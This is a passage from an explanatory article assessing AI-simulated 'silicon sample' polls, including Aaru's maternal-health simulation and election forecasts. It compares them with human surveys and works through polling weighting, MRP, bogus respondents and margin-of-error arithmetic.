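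The numbers do not seem to have spread much further as poll results. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne repeated the 88% and the 43.6% in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), but only to explain why it leaves such figures out of its averages. No official appears to have quoted them, although the campaign announced a partnership with the US Department of Health and Human Services in May. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported the partnership and disclosed that Heartland Forward had sponsored an Axios event. The campaign's slides on the Agriculture Department's website cite deaths and costs but contain no opinion figures.

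### Comparisons with surveys of people

Axios's sentence about doctors is true, regardless of the evidence behind it. In August, the research company SSRS surveyed 1,904 adults, randomly sampled from its own panel, for the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania. It found that 87% were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider gives trustworthy information about public health, including 46% who were very confident. The center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026) shows nearly the same share before and after Aaru's simulation, with 86% in February and 87% in April. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 86% of adults have at least a fair amount of trust in their own doctor or provider, about the same as in January.

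"A majority" is therefore a considerable understatement. Axios did not need a simulation to make the point, because both organizations had asked real people the question earlier in the year.

The 34-point difference from Annenberg's result does not mean that Aaru's 52.6% for physicians was wrong by that much, because the questions differed. Annenberg asks respondents about their own provider and about public health in general, while Aaru asked about physicians as messengers on maternal health. The format may have differed as well. If Aaru's respondents had to pick a few messengers from a long list, every share would be lower than if they had rated each one separately. Nobody outside Aaru and its client can tell whether they did without seeing the question's wording.

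Gallup's question about professions is a somewhat closer match, because it also concerns doctors and nurses in general. Nurses scored 75% in December 2025, 18 points above medical doctors, and Gallup notes that they have ranked first for more than two decades. In Aaru's simulation, the two professions are half a point apart, so it may have missed a long-standing preference for nurses. But Gallup asks about honesty and ethics, and someone who thinks nurses are more honest might still trust a doctor more on the causes of maternal deaths.

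The summary also allows a small check of the simulation against itself. Heartland Forward says that physicians have majority trust in every audience, and its audiences include men and women. If men and women each make up half of the sample and the overall figure is 52.6%, then neither can be above 55.2%, because the other would have to fall below 50%:

(50 + 55.2) / 2 = 52.6

The two sexes therefore differ by about 5 points at most. Silver's colleague reports that academic studies tend to find too little variation between groups in simulated samples. A narrow gap here would fit that pattern, but it would also fit a public in which men and women really agree. The simulation did produce large gaps elsewhere. Women were 14.9 points more likely than men to be extremely concerned about maternal mortality, and 51.1% of Black respondents were extremely concerned, compared with 28.8% of white respondents.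 Human surveys also find some differences between groups in trust. White adults and people with college degrees are more likely than others to trust their doctor, according to KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard*.

### Is maternal mortality a serious problem to 88% of Americans?

The campaign also paid for a poll of real people. KAConsulting, the firm of Kellyanne Conway, a former adviser to President Trump, surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 16 July. Axios' *Poll* gives the sample size, the dates and the 3-point margin of error, but Axios had given readers no such details about the simulation. Of the voters surveyed, 77% said that maternal health in America needs to improve.

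KAConsulting then gave the voters information about maternal deaths and asked again, and the share rose to 86%. Femtech Insider's *Poll finds broad bipartisan support for maternal healthcare* reports that the information included health costs and the fact that 84% of pregnancy-related deaths are preventable. Some of the largest changes were among voters who had known least about the subject, including Republican women (21 points) and Trump voters (17 points). The 86% therefore measures opinion among voters who have just read the campaign's case, which most Americans have not.

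Aaru's 88% is 11 points above the first figure and 2 points above the second. Several explanations are equally plausible. Simulations may tend to return the opinions of informed people, because a language model has learned from a large amount of text about the maternal health crisis, somewhat like a voter who has just read a briefing. However, fewer than half of the synthetic respondents knew that the US has a higher death rate than comparable countries, so Aaru's system did not simply give every persona the model's own knowledge. The gap may also reflect the difference between calling something a serious problem and saying that it needs to improve, the difference between registered voters and all adults, or the four months of campaigning between the two studies. Aaru's questions may also have contained information of their own.

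Wording alone can move such figures by far more than 11 points. In January the nonprofit Center Forward polled 1,206 registered voters about women's health. In its *Women's Health Topline* (2026), only 16% said that the health system does a poor or very poor job of meeting women's needs during pregnancy, while 38% said so about the period after pregnancy. Yet 95% called it important for policymakers to ensure that women have access to prenatal care. A campaigner could cite this survey to argue either that the public is fairly content with care during pregnancy or that almost everyone wants the government to protect it.

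Center Forward also found that 91% considered it important to ensure access to paid family leave, 12 points more than the share of Aaru's simulated respondents who supported paid maternity leave from employers. The simulation's figure was therefore higher than one human poll's on the seriousness of the problem and lower than another's on leave. Because the questions differed in each case, these gaps don't show a consistent error in either direction.

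A Harris Poll survey also produced a figure of 88%, but this does not confirm Aaru's result. Harris surveyed 4,154 adults from 24 to 30 March, within days of Heartland Forward's release, and 88% of the women said that more should be done to make childbirth safer. AJMC (2026), a medical journal's website, covered the survey in September. Harris asked a different question from Aaru's, and its figure is for women only, while Aaru's is for all adults. That matters because women and men differed considerably in Aaru's own simulation, at least in how many were extremely concerned.

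Two of Aaru's other figures are closer to those from surveys of people. In The Harris Poll's *Second Annual State of Maternal Health Report* (2024), 40% knew that the US has one of the highest maternal mortality rates among developed countries, compared with Aaru's 43.6% for a similar statement. The figures on complications are even closer. In a survey of Georgia residents by Emory University and Research!America, 57% had experienced complications during pregnancy or knew someone who had (Research!America, *New survey illustrates scale of maternal health crisis in Georgia*), compared with Aaru's figure of nearly 60%. Emory University (2023) reported 65% for rural areas and 56% for urban ones, while Aaru's figures were 67.7% for rural respondents and less than 57% for the rest.

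This is the most favorable evidence for Aaru, but it has two possible explanations. The simulation may have inferred from other material how common such experiences are and where they are more common. Or the model may have learned from the Georgia survey itself, or from reports about it, since the results had been public for more than two years. In that case, Aaru's numbers would be accurate because Georgians had answered a pollster's questions in 2023. A survey of one state also may not reflect the whole country, and knowing someone with complications is a broader category than being close to them.

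Heartland Forward could have tested the simulation simply by putting Aaru's exact questions to 1,000 randomly chosen adults in the same month. By the usual formula, a result of 88% in such a poll has a margin of error of only 2 points. If the true share had been 77%, the poll would almost certainly have revealed the mistake, provided that the people who answered resembled those who did not. KAConsulting interviewed enough voters in July for such a check, but none of its questions that Axios and Femtech Insider describe is close enough to one of Aaru's to show whether the simulation was right.

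## Conventional polls that already depend on models

Weatherby and Recht trace the appeal of silicon sampling to ordinary polling's reliance on statistical models. So few people answer polls that pollsters use models to correct their samples, and once they depend heavily on those models, interviews start to look like an expense to cut. In the April post on Theory of Computing Report, Recht writes that the published number is now the pollster's estimate of the percentage of the population that would say yes, given the sample and the pollster's beliefs about the population, rather than the percentage of people in the sample who said yes. Once polls work this way, doing without people "feels like a logical conclusion".

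This account of the appeal is plausible, but it creates a problem for the essay. If ordinary polls are already partly simulated, a silicon sample may differ from them only in degree. If so, an objection to silicon samples would partly apply to every poll.

### Weighting, worked through

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. Of the 600 college graduates, 360 (60%) say yes, as do 160 (40%) of the 400 people without a degree. The raw result is 520 out of 1,000, or 52%.

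But graduates make up only 40% of the population, so the sample has too many of them. The pollster gives each respondent a weight, which is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

graduates: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

non-graduates: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50

Each graduate now counts as two thirds of a person, and each non-graduate as one and a half. The 360 yeses from graduates therefore count as 240, and the 160 from non-graduates also count as 240. The weighted result is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%, so the weighting alone has turned a majority into a minority.

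The correction is valid if the people in each group who answered have the same opinions, on average, as those who did not. The 400 non-graduates can then represent all non-graduates, even though too few non-graduates replied. Pollsters can check the size of each group against the census, but they cannot check this assumption in the same way because it concerns the opinions of people who did not answer.

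Enns and Marshall give an example of how weighting fails, which Morris retells in Strength In Numbers. Suppose the less-educated people who answer a survey are more interested in politics than those who don't. Weighting then gives these unusual respondents more influence without adding any of the missing people to the sample. In the numbers above, suppose that 50% of all non-graduates would say yes, although only 40% of those who replied did. The true population figure is then (0.40 × 60) + (0.60 × 50) = 54%, so the raw result was 2 points too low and the weighted one is 6 points too low. If the true share among non-graduates was instead 30%, the population figure is 42%, and weighting has cut the error from 10 points to 6. The pollster cannot tell from the interviews alone which case is true.

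Leaving the correction out can also make polls less accurate. In 2016, voters with more education were more likely to support Hillary Clinton. AAPOR (2023), the professional association of American survey researchers, found that adjusting for the surplus of graduates among respondents was critical that year and that many polls did not do it. Under a third of polls in the battleground states made this adjustment, according to Literary Hub's *How Pollsters Got the 2016 Election So Wrong*. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* estimated that weighting by education would have improved the polls by 4 points.

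Pollsters now correct for much more. Pew Research Center weights its panel by a dozen variables, and in 2025 it added how people had voted in the last presidential election. New research had found that this tends to improve accuracy or at least does no harm. But Pew warns in *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* that the benefit may not last, because the kinds of people who refuse to take part can change.

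Some of the newer variables are themselves estimates. The *New York Times*/Siena poll weights on a "synthetic 2024 vote", which combines respondents' memory of their vote with voter records and fills in missing answers statistically. As Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Survey Statistics* explains, it also weights on a support score, which predicts each person's 2024 vote from other traits. UMass Lowell (2026) matched its Maine respondents to a "modeled frame" of the state's registered voters, which combines a government survey with an exit poll. Recht's description fits such polls well.

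### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Simple weighting breaks down when the groups get small. Suppose a pollster wants to correct for sex, four age groups, four racial groups, five levels of education and fifty states, all at once. That makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 50 = 8,000 combinations, or cells, and a sample of 1,000 people leaves at least 7,000 of them empty. An empty cell contains nobody whose answer could count for more. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) gets around this with a model that estimates opinion in every cell:

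1. List the cells and find out, usually from census data, how many people belong to each.
2. Put the question to a sample of people and record their traits.
3. Fit a regression, a formula that predicts the chance of a yes from those traits. It has a separate adjustment for each age group, each level of education, each state and so on. The estimate for young graduates in Maine therefore draws on the answers of all the young people, all the graduates and all the Mainers in the sample.
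4. Pull the adjustments for thinly sampled groups toward the average, so that a handful of odd answers cannot produce an extreme estimate. This is the "multilevel" part.
5. Use the formula to predict the share of yeses in every cell, including the empty ones.
6. Add up the cells according to their size:

estimate = Σ(N × p) / ΣN

Here N is the number of people in a cell and p is the predicted share of yes answers. For a single state, the pollster adds up only that state's cells.

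A simplified calculation shows how strong the pull in the fourth step can be. Suppose a national sample includes nine people from Mississippi, and seven of them (78%) say yes. From the answers of similar people elsewhere, the model would expect 50%. If states typically differ from such expectations by about 5 points, the weight on the nine answers is:

(9 / 0.25) / (9 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.05²) = 36 / 436 ≈ 0.08

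The 0.25 is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, and 0.05² is the variance between states. The estimate for Mississippi is (0.08 × 78) + (0.92 × 50), or about 52%. If the state had 900 respondents and 78% said yes, the weight on their answers would rise to 0.90 and the estimate to 75%.

In an empty cell, MRP comes close to silicon sampling, because the pollster assigns an opinion to a kind of person nobody interviewed. Recht writes that polls of this type are "inputting a lot of simulated reality", which is a fair description of the empty cells.

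### One set of interviews, five results

In September 2016, Cohn arranged an experiment that shows how much the pollster's choices matter. The *New York Times* and Siena College had asked 867 people on Florida's voter rolls about Clinton and Donald Trump. Cohn sent the raw data to four outside teams and let each analyze it as it liked. Gelman (2016), who was on one of the teams, lists the results in *Trump +1 in Florida*.

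| Team | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton ahead by 4 points |
| Franklin | Clinton ahead by 3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton ahead by 1 |
| *New York Times* and Siena College | Clinton ahead by 1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Rothschild and Gelman | Trump ahead by 1 |

The teams all used the same interviews, so question wording and chance differences between samples can't explain any of the spread in their results. They made different decisions about who was likely to vote and what the electorate would look like. Gelman's team used MRP and adjusted for party registration because the sample contained more registered Democrats than the 2012 electorate would suggest, even after allowing for expected changes. This adjustment was the main reason for the team's unusual result.

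Recht overstates the result when he cites the experiment as evidence that different models can move an estimate far outside the margin of error. With 867 respondents, the margin is 3.3 points for one candidate's share and about twice that for the lead, because a point that one candidate gains is usually a point that the other loses. A 5-point range in the lead falls inside the margin for the lead. Gelman was surprised by the range at first, then worked out that it amounts to a standard deviation of only about 1 point in each candidate's share. HuffPost more accurately describes the result as error that the margin does not account for, because any error from the teams' choices comes on top of the chance error.

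Trump won Florida by a little over 1 point, so the estimate furthest from the others was the most accurate. One state's result is not enough to show that the team's method was better. But Gelman later wrote on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science that he regretted not thinking more about whether mainstream pollsters were adjusting their numbers enough.

Ten years later, Morris (2026) did a similar exercise alone in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, weighting one set of answers about the congressional elections to different benchmarks for party identification. The published figures had the Democrats ahead by 7.1 points. Using only the latest benchmark raised the lead to 7.9, counting independents who lean toward a party as its supporters raised it to 8.7, and a finer breakdown of party raised it to 9.2. Morris considers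 all of these choices defensible.

The differences can be much larger in primaries. Before Wisconsin's primary in August 2026, the polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, but she lost by about 1. Morris weighted one pollster's interviews to match the people who turn out for an August primary, which cut that poll's error on the margin from about 24 points to about 10.

### Gelman's and Morris's replies

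Weatherby and Recht had earlier attacked forecasts of the 2024 presidential election, writing that forecasters had promised a "razor thin" result and that Trump then won every swing state. Gelman answered in March 2025 on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science that the forecasters had made no such promise. A 50-50 forecast means that either candidate may win, perhaps easily, and people don't accuse the weather service of giving up when it forecasts a 50% chance of rain. Before the vote, Silver and Morris had both written that a normal-sized polling error could give one candidate all seven swing states.

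Gelman is right about what the forecasters wrote. Weatherby and Recht could still reply that a forecast that allows for a sweep by either side is little use to readers, and Gelman partly agrees. *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* opens by granting that there is too much political polling.

Gelman says statistical correction in polls is not new. The early Gallup polls used quotas, which set how many people of each kind interviewers had to find. A quota is a correction built into the design of a poll, and it needs the same assumptions as a correction made afterwards. Polls missed badly in 1948 and 1980, long before response rates collapsed. Gelman estimates that errors from sources other than chance roughly double the stated margin of error, and that they always have.

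Recent results support Gelman against the charge that polls have become useless. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) covers 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. They missed the margin between the two parties by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. Yet Gelman's history also helps Recht, because if no poll was ever a random sample, pollsters have always had to make assumptions about people they did not interview.

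Morris accepts nearly all of Recht's premise. In Morris's account, every poll falls somewhere on a line from pure design, where the pollster works to get a representative sample, to pure modeling, where the pollster repairs an unrepresentative one. Falling response rates have pushed almost everyone toward modeling. Recht links to the article in October as evidence that models are replacing conversations with people, but Morris's conclusion is that pollsters should be more open about their errors. Morris asks them to do three things:

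- Publish the results of several defensible weightings, such as a lead of 7 points by one method and 9 by another.
- Test how far the result moves if they also weight on a trait that has no official count, such as ideology. In Wisconsin, this moved Hong's margin by about 11 points.
- Simulate how wrong the poll would be if people's opinions affected their willingness to answer. Rebecca Andridge, Brady West and others proposed a way to do this in 2019, and have since tried it on 18 pre-election polls.

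Morris admits that none of this makes a poll more accurate, but some evidence links openness with accuracy. In 2024, the more transparent pollsters that did not use random samples missed the presidential margin by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 for pollsters that used random samples. That analysis comes partly from Verasight, which also conducts Morris's polls.

Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, grants that decisions about sampling, weighting and likely voters can change a poll's results dramatically, but holds that correcting real answers differs in kind from predicting what a poll would find. This distinction doesn't depend on whether AI is used, since Silver Bulletin also regards MRP as closer to a forecast than to a poll and leaves MRP results out of its averages. It considers it extremely misleading when practitioners write as though they had collected new data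 in every state or district.

### When opinion shifts

A change in public opinion helps show whether the difference is one of kind or degree. Suppose that, a month after the poll in the weighting example, support has fallen from 40% to 30% among non-graduates and stayed at 60% among graduates. A new poll with the same mix of respondents gives (0.40 × 60%) + (0.60 × 30%) = 42%, down from 48%. The weights have not changed, so the whole drop comes from the new answers.

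MRP would also pick up most of a change this broad, because the model can estimate it from the answers of 400 non-graduates. It would do much worse with a change in one small state. If the number of yeses among the nine respondents in Mississippi fell from seven to two, the raw share there would drop from 78% to 22%, but the estimate would move only from about 52% to 48%. The model gives little weight to so few answers, which protects the estimate from a few odd ones but would also hide a real collapse in support.

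If a firm repeated a silicon sample a month later with the same model and the same profiles, it would get the same result, apart from random variation, unless it added something new, such as recent news.

Recht's October post describes a method called survey calibration, which makes the comparison exact. It combines a model's predictions with a correction from the interviews:

estimate = average prediction for the population + weighted average of (answer − prediction) in the sample

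Suppose a crude model predicts 50% for everybody. In the first month's interviews, graduates are 10 points above the prediction and non-graduates are 10 points below it, so the correction is (0.40 × 10) − (0.60 × 10) = −2, and the estimate is 48%. In the second month, graduates are still 10 points above the prediction, but non-graduates are 20 points below it, so the correction is (0.40 × 10) − (0.60 × 20) = −8, and the estimate is 42%. Without the corrections from the interviews, the estimate would have been 50% in both months.

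Recht remarks that someone who really believes in the model can throw the correction out. A silicon sample does this, removing the only part of the formula that depends on what people think this month. A poll can rely on a model to any degree and still draw on current opinion if it includes some interviews, but without them the estimate is only the model's prediction. Samples that mix real and simulated answers keep some of the correction. The success of polls that combine models with interviews doesn't show that the model would work alone, because the interviews were correcting it.

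A poll can still miss a change in opinion. If the non-graduates who turned against the proposal also stopped answering surveys, the result would stay near 48%. Weighting can also hide a change. Morris's published figures used a three-year average of party identification, which responds slowly when people change parties, and the lead was 0.8 points larger with the latest year's figure alone. The latest year's figure comes from a survey with its own margin of error, so the newer result was not necessarily better. Weighting on past vote is less likely to hide a change. As Morris explains to a reader, it fixes only what people did at the last election, so growing discontent among Trump's former voters still affects the result.

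Even if polls and simulations differ in kind, a good model may be more accurate than a badly weighted poll when opinion is stable and pollsters have measured it many times. The simulated people that Morris and colleagues tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

### Bogus and AI-written answers

The correction from interviews depends on people answering truthfully. Many online polls are opt-in, so people sign themselves up and collect a small reward for each survey. This attracts what Pew calls bogus respondents, who just want to finish and make no effort to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analyzed an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults that Pew ran in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. Of the respondents,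 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up. At least one of four such trap questions caught 18% of them.

Bogus respondents tend to say yes whatever the question and to pick answers near the top of a list. When the statement that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally came first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it came second.

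Removing these people did not always improve the results. Before screening, the survey had Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Mercer's three screening methods put Harris ahead by 3, 6 and 7 points. The bogus respondents had leaned heavily toward Trump, probably because many of them named the winner. Their answers had offset a surplus of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. One of the methods, matching people to voter records, mostly removed genuine respondents who had declined to give their names and addresses.

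Mercer classified about 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated. That figure is two years old and includes only answers in an easily recognized style, so the share may now be higher. In a more recent preprint, researchers at Prolific found that AI had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses on 12 platforms, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). Prolific sells access to online respondents, so it has an interest in a low number.

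The incentive to cheat is large. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Kennedy calculates that someone with five bots, each taking 200 surveys a day at a dollar per survey, could make $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, whose members take fewer than two surveys a month, a cheat would earn about $22. A pollster with such bots in its opt-in panel is unknowingly doing some silicon sampling.

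These errors also affect tests of silicon samples, because researchers usually judge a simulation by how closely it matches a human survey. In Mercer's data, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Suppose 7% of a sample say yes to everything, and 2% of the others hold some rare belief. The survey result would be (0.07 × 100) + (0.93 × 2), or about 9%. A simulation that returned the correct 2% would seem to be 7 points off, and a firm that tuned its model to match the survey would train it to reproduce the error.

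Kennedy notes that opt-in polls can do about as well as random ones on broad questions, such as presidential approval among all adults. They go wrong mainly on young adults and on rare behavior and beliefs. Recruiting a panel at random keeps out most of the cheats, but people can still refuse to take part. A Pew Research Center (2026) survey in July had a cumulative response rate of 3%, so even a simulation that matched Pew's figures exactly could reproduce an error in them.

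## Aaru's simulation of the 2024 presidential election

Election results are a firmer test of a simulation than another survey is, because officials count the votes. On the eve of the 2024 presidential election, the news site Semafor published forecasts for the seven battleground states by Aaru, the company behind the maternal health poll.

### The company and its method

Cameron Fink, Ned Koh and John Kessler founded Aaru in March 2024, when Kessler was 15 and the other two were 18 and 19. A funding round in December 2025 gave Aaru a headline valuation of $1 billion, according to Roytburg (2026) in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*. Some investors in that round bought in at a lower valuation, and the company's annual recurring revenue was still under $10 million. Its clients include EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer.

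Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, describes the early method. Aaru used census data to copy the make-up of a voting district and gave each synthetic respondent hundreds of traits, from aspirations to family relationships. These "agents" followed the news and worked through several steps before answering. A typical poll used about 5,000 of them, took at most 90 seconds and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of people. After a gunman shot Donald Trump in July 2024, many agents switched to Trump, and many switched back within hours as more news about the gunman came out. Albergotti gives no evidence that real voters did the same.

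Aaru now also builds its agents from records such as credit card purchases and food-delivery orders. Koh told Roytburg that competitors who train on surveys inherit the biases of respondents who lie, while Aaru trains on what people do. Koh did not disclose the system's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how much the purchase records add.

Aaru's favorite evidence comes from a survey of 3,600 people in 30 countries by its partner EY, in which 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. According to Koh, only 20 to 30% of heirs do, and Aaru's simulation, run without access to the survey answers, gave about 40%. If those figures are right, the simulation predicted behavior better than the survey did, but it was far off on what people say they intend to do. Silver Bulletin is skeptical of such examples from a report by Aaru and EY, because the report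 reads like an advertisement and Aaru made no prediction ahead of time.

Aaru also says it came within 371 votes of the result in the June 2024 New York congressional primary, in which George Latimer beat Jamaal Bowman by 58.7% to 41.3%, and within 2,000 votes in New York City's mayoral primary. Neither Albergotti nor Roytburg says that Aaru published either forecast before the vote. Even a perfect model with 5,000 agents would come within 371 votes only about half the time, because its result typically varies by 0.7 percentage points from run to run, and 371 votes is a little under half a point if 80,000 people voted.

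### The forecast and the result

For the presidential race, Aaru simulated at least 1,000 voters in each of seven key states and let them read the news up to midnight on Sunday, 3 November. It ran the simulation several times and gave Semafor a probability for each state. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) lists these probabilities. Trump later won all seven states.

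| State | Aaru's favorite | Probability of winning | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% | Yes |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% | Yes |
| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% | Yes |
| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% | No |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% | No |
| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% | No |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% | No |

Aaru also forecast three Senate races. It gave the Republicans in Montana and Nebraska each a better than 90% chance of winning, and both won. It gave Sherrod Brown a 54.2% chance in Ohio, but he lost.

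Aaru called three of the seven battleground states correctly. The probabilities in the table add up to 4.2, so it should have expected to call only about four correctly even if every probability was exactly right. Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) is therefore too harsh in counting the four misses as a failure. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, averages the squared gaps between 100% and the probability given to each actual winner. Aaru scored 0.226 across the seven states, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by giving both candidates 50% everywhere. This small advantage means little, because battleground states tend to swing together and so are not seven separate tests.

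The national forecast is harder still to judge. On 2 November, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the presidency, and Silver Bulletin's forecast, which relied on polls of people, gave her 48.2%. Trump's victory therefore favors Silver Bulletin, but only just. It had given the winner about 51.8%, and Aaru had given him 49.5%. Someone who had thought each forecast equally likely to be the right one should now give Silver Bulletin's a probability of:

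51.8 / (51.8 + 49.5) = 51.1%

One election changes that person's opinion by about one point. By the usual margin-of-error formula, distinguishing a true rate of 50.5% from one of 48.2% would take about 1,800 elections, or more than 7,000 years of presidential races. Semafor reports that Silver Bulletin's forecast had shifted slightly toward Harris by election day.

A forecast of vote shares would have been more informative, because anyone could measure how far off it was. Albergotti reports that in September 2024 Aaru forecast Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points. Trump won it by about 1.5 points, so the forecast was off by nearly 6. But Aaru made it about seven weeks before the election and may have changed it later.

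### "Within the margin of error"

The day after the election, Fink defended the forecast to Semafor by saying that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that 53-47 is not significantly different from 48-52. This is fair, and Gelman defended the human forecasters of 2024 in much the same way. But if no result could have counted against the forecast, the election can't be evidence of its accuracy either. Fink nevertheless said in the same interview that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling.

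The other defense was that Aaru was "within the margin of error — so we did well". Silver Bulletin calls the term meaningless for a sample of AI agents, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a model puts a candidate at 56%, and the candidate gets 50% of the vote. The formula for the margin of error then gives these results:

| Synthetic respondents | Margin of error | Range around 56% | Actual error | Truth inside the range? |
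|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±6.2 points | 49.8 to 62.2 | 6 points | Yes |
| 500 | ±4.4 | 51.6 to 60.4 | 6 | No |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 54.6 to 57.4 | 6 | No |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | 55.6 to 56.4 | 6 | No |

As with any silicon sample, the margin reflects only the variation between runs, so it shrinks while the error stays at 6 points. In general, if m is the share that the model would give after endless runs, t is the true share and n is the number of synthetic respondents, then:

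average squared error = (m − t)² + m(1 − m) / n

Only the second term depends on n. Increasing the number of respondents from 500 to 50,000 lowers the square root of the total from about 6.4 points to 6.0.

A firm can also choose its own margin of error, since extra synthetic respondents cost almost nothing. In the example, a company that ran only 250 of them could truthfully say that the result fell within its margin, while a company that ran more with the same model could not. Fink's claim is also flawed because the margin applies to a share of the vote, but the state figures Aaru gave Semafor were probabilities of winning. A 63.3% chance of Harris winning a state could correspond to a lead of one point or four.

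To give a useful margin of error, Aaru would need a record of how far its earlier forecasts had missed. It could build that record by publishing forecasts of many races, each before the vote.

### Simulations of the 2026 midterms

Aaru does not appear to have published a forecast of the November 2026 midterms, but it did have political customers. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were polling Aaru's agents about candidates and Trump's handling of issues, and using them to predict how voters would respond to advertisements. The strategists told Axios that the platform reproduced the voters of a particular area well. Aaru's clients may have received forecasts of their races, but only they can compare those forecasts with the results. Other companies were selling similar tools. Ramos's *An Oklahoma consulting firm is selling an AI tool*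 (2026) describes one, the "Brains of Oklahomans".

The Democrats won by far more than polls had indicated. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). A week after the vote, they led the national House vote by 13.5 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026), and the lead grew to about 14 points as counting continued.

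Researchers at the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford had simulated that vote during the campaign. The American Political Science Association announced their article, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), *Polling Without People*, on 16 November. Their design follows a branch of survey research that studies the mental steps people take to answer a question:

1. Each synthetic respondent gets a biography and memories of important events.
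2. Some of them, chosen at random, form a judgment from news that the researchers show them. The rest, called retrievers, see no news.
3. Each one goes through several stages of reasoning to answer whether it will vote, and for whom.
4. MRP turns the answers into estimates for the country and for each district.

The simulation covered a single week and put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of persistent leftward bias. They also ran a simpler version with only demographic traits. The detail added in the full version moved the estimate toward the Democrats, which they call the correct direction. Respondents who saw news were more Democratic than retrievers, though this difference is very uncertain.

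The simulation was much closer to the actual vote than to the polls. It overestimated the Democrats by about 5 points, and the polling average from that week underestimated them by about 5 points, so the simulation was roughly as accurate as the polls on this one number.

But the Democratic lean in Aaru's simulation may have been easy to see because the 2024 election was close. The 2025 paper *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* found the same lean in simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections, all of which were close nationally. The more detail a language model had written into the personas, the more Democratic the simulated electorate became, until every state voted for the Democratic candidate. In a Democratic landslide, the same lean can look like an accurate prediction.

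In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns ran a test with more races. They drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive Senate elections, using a population model they had matched to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. They then had GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

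| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin between the parties (root-mean-square error) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Part of each error was a bias common to all the races. Removing it leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and about 5.1 for the polls, so the simulation was also somewhat worse at estimating differences between states. Verasight has a commercial interest in this result, and 14 races from a single year are too few to be conclusive. Still, these errors provide the kind of error range that Aaru lacked. If future errors are of similar size, the margin of error on a simulated lead in a Senate race is about 1.96 × 8.3, or 16 points either way.

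Two careful simulations of the same midterms erred in opposite directions, one favoring the Democrats and the other the Republicans. They covered different contests and used different methods, but a buyer who received either forecast in October could not have known which way to correct it.

The polls also did poorly. In the last week of October, the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), with 3,915 likely voters, had the Democrats ahead by 53% to 44%. Its stated margin of 1.7 points allows for an error of about 3.4 points in the lead, but the lead was off by at least 4.5. Before the vote, Nuttycombe and Foley had warned of one likely cause in *Total Recall Bias*. Suppose a sample correctly includes 50 Trump voters in every 100, but five of them have turned against Trump and no longer admit to having voted for him. A pollster who weights by past vote sees 45 and counts each of them as 1.11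 people to get back to 50, which gives loyal Trump voters too much influence. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated the resulting error at about 2 points, less than half of what the polls missed by.

Pollsters can look for such a mistake by asking the same people again or checking their answers against earlier ones. Simulations may also repeat it, because they often learn about current opinion from polls. In October, Wheeler informally tested how polls affect chatbots' election predictions (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). Ten chatbots that had read polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own forecast all predicted that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six of them predicted that the Republicans would win the Senate.

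### Why an election is the easiest test

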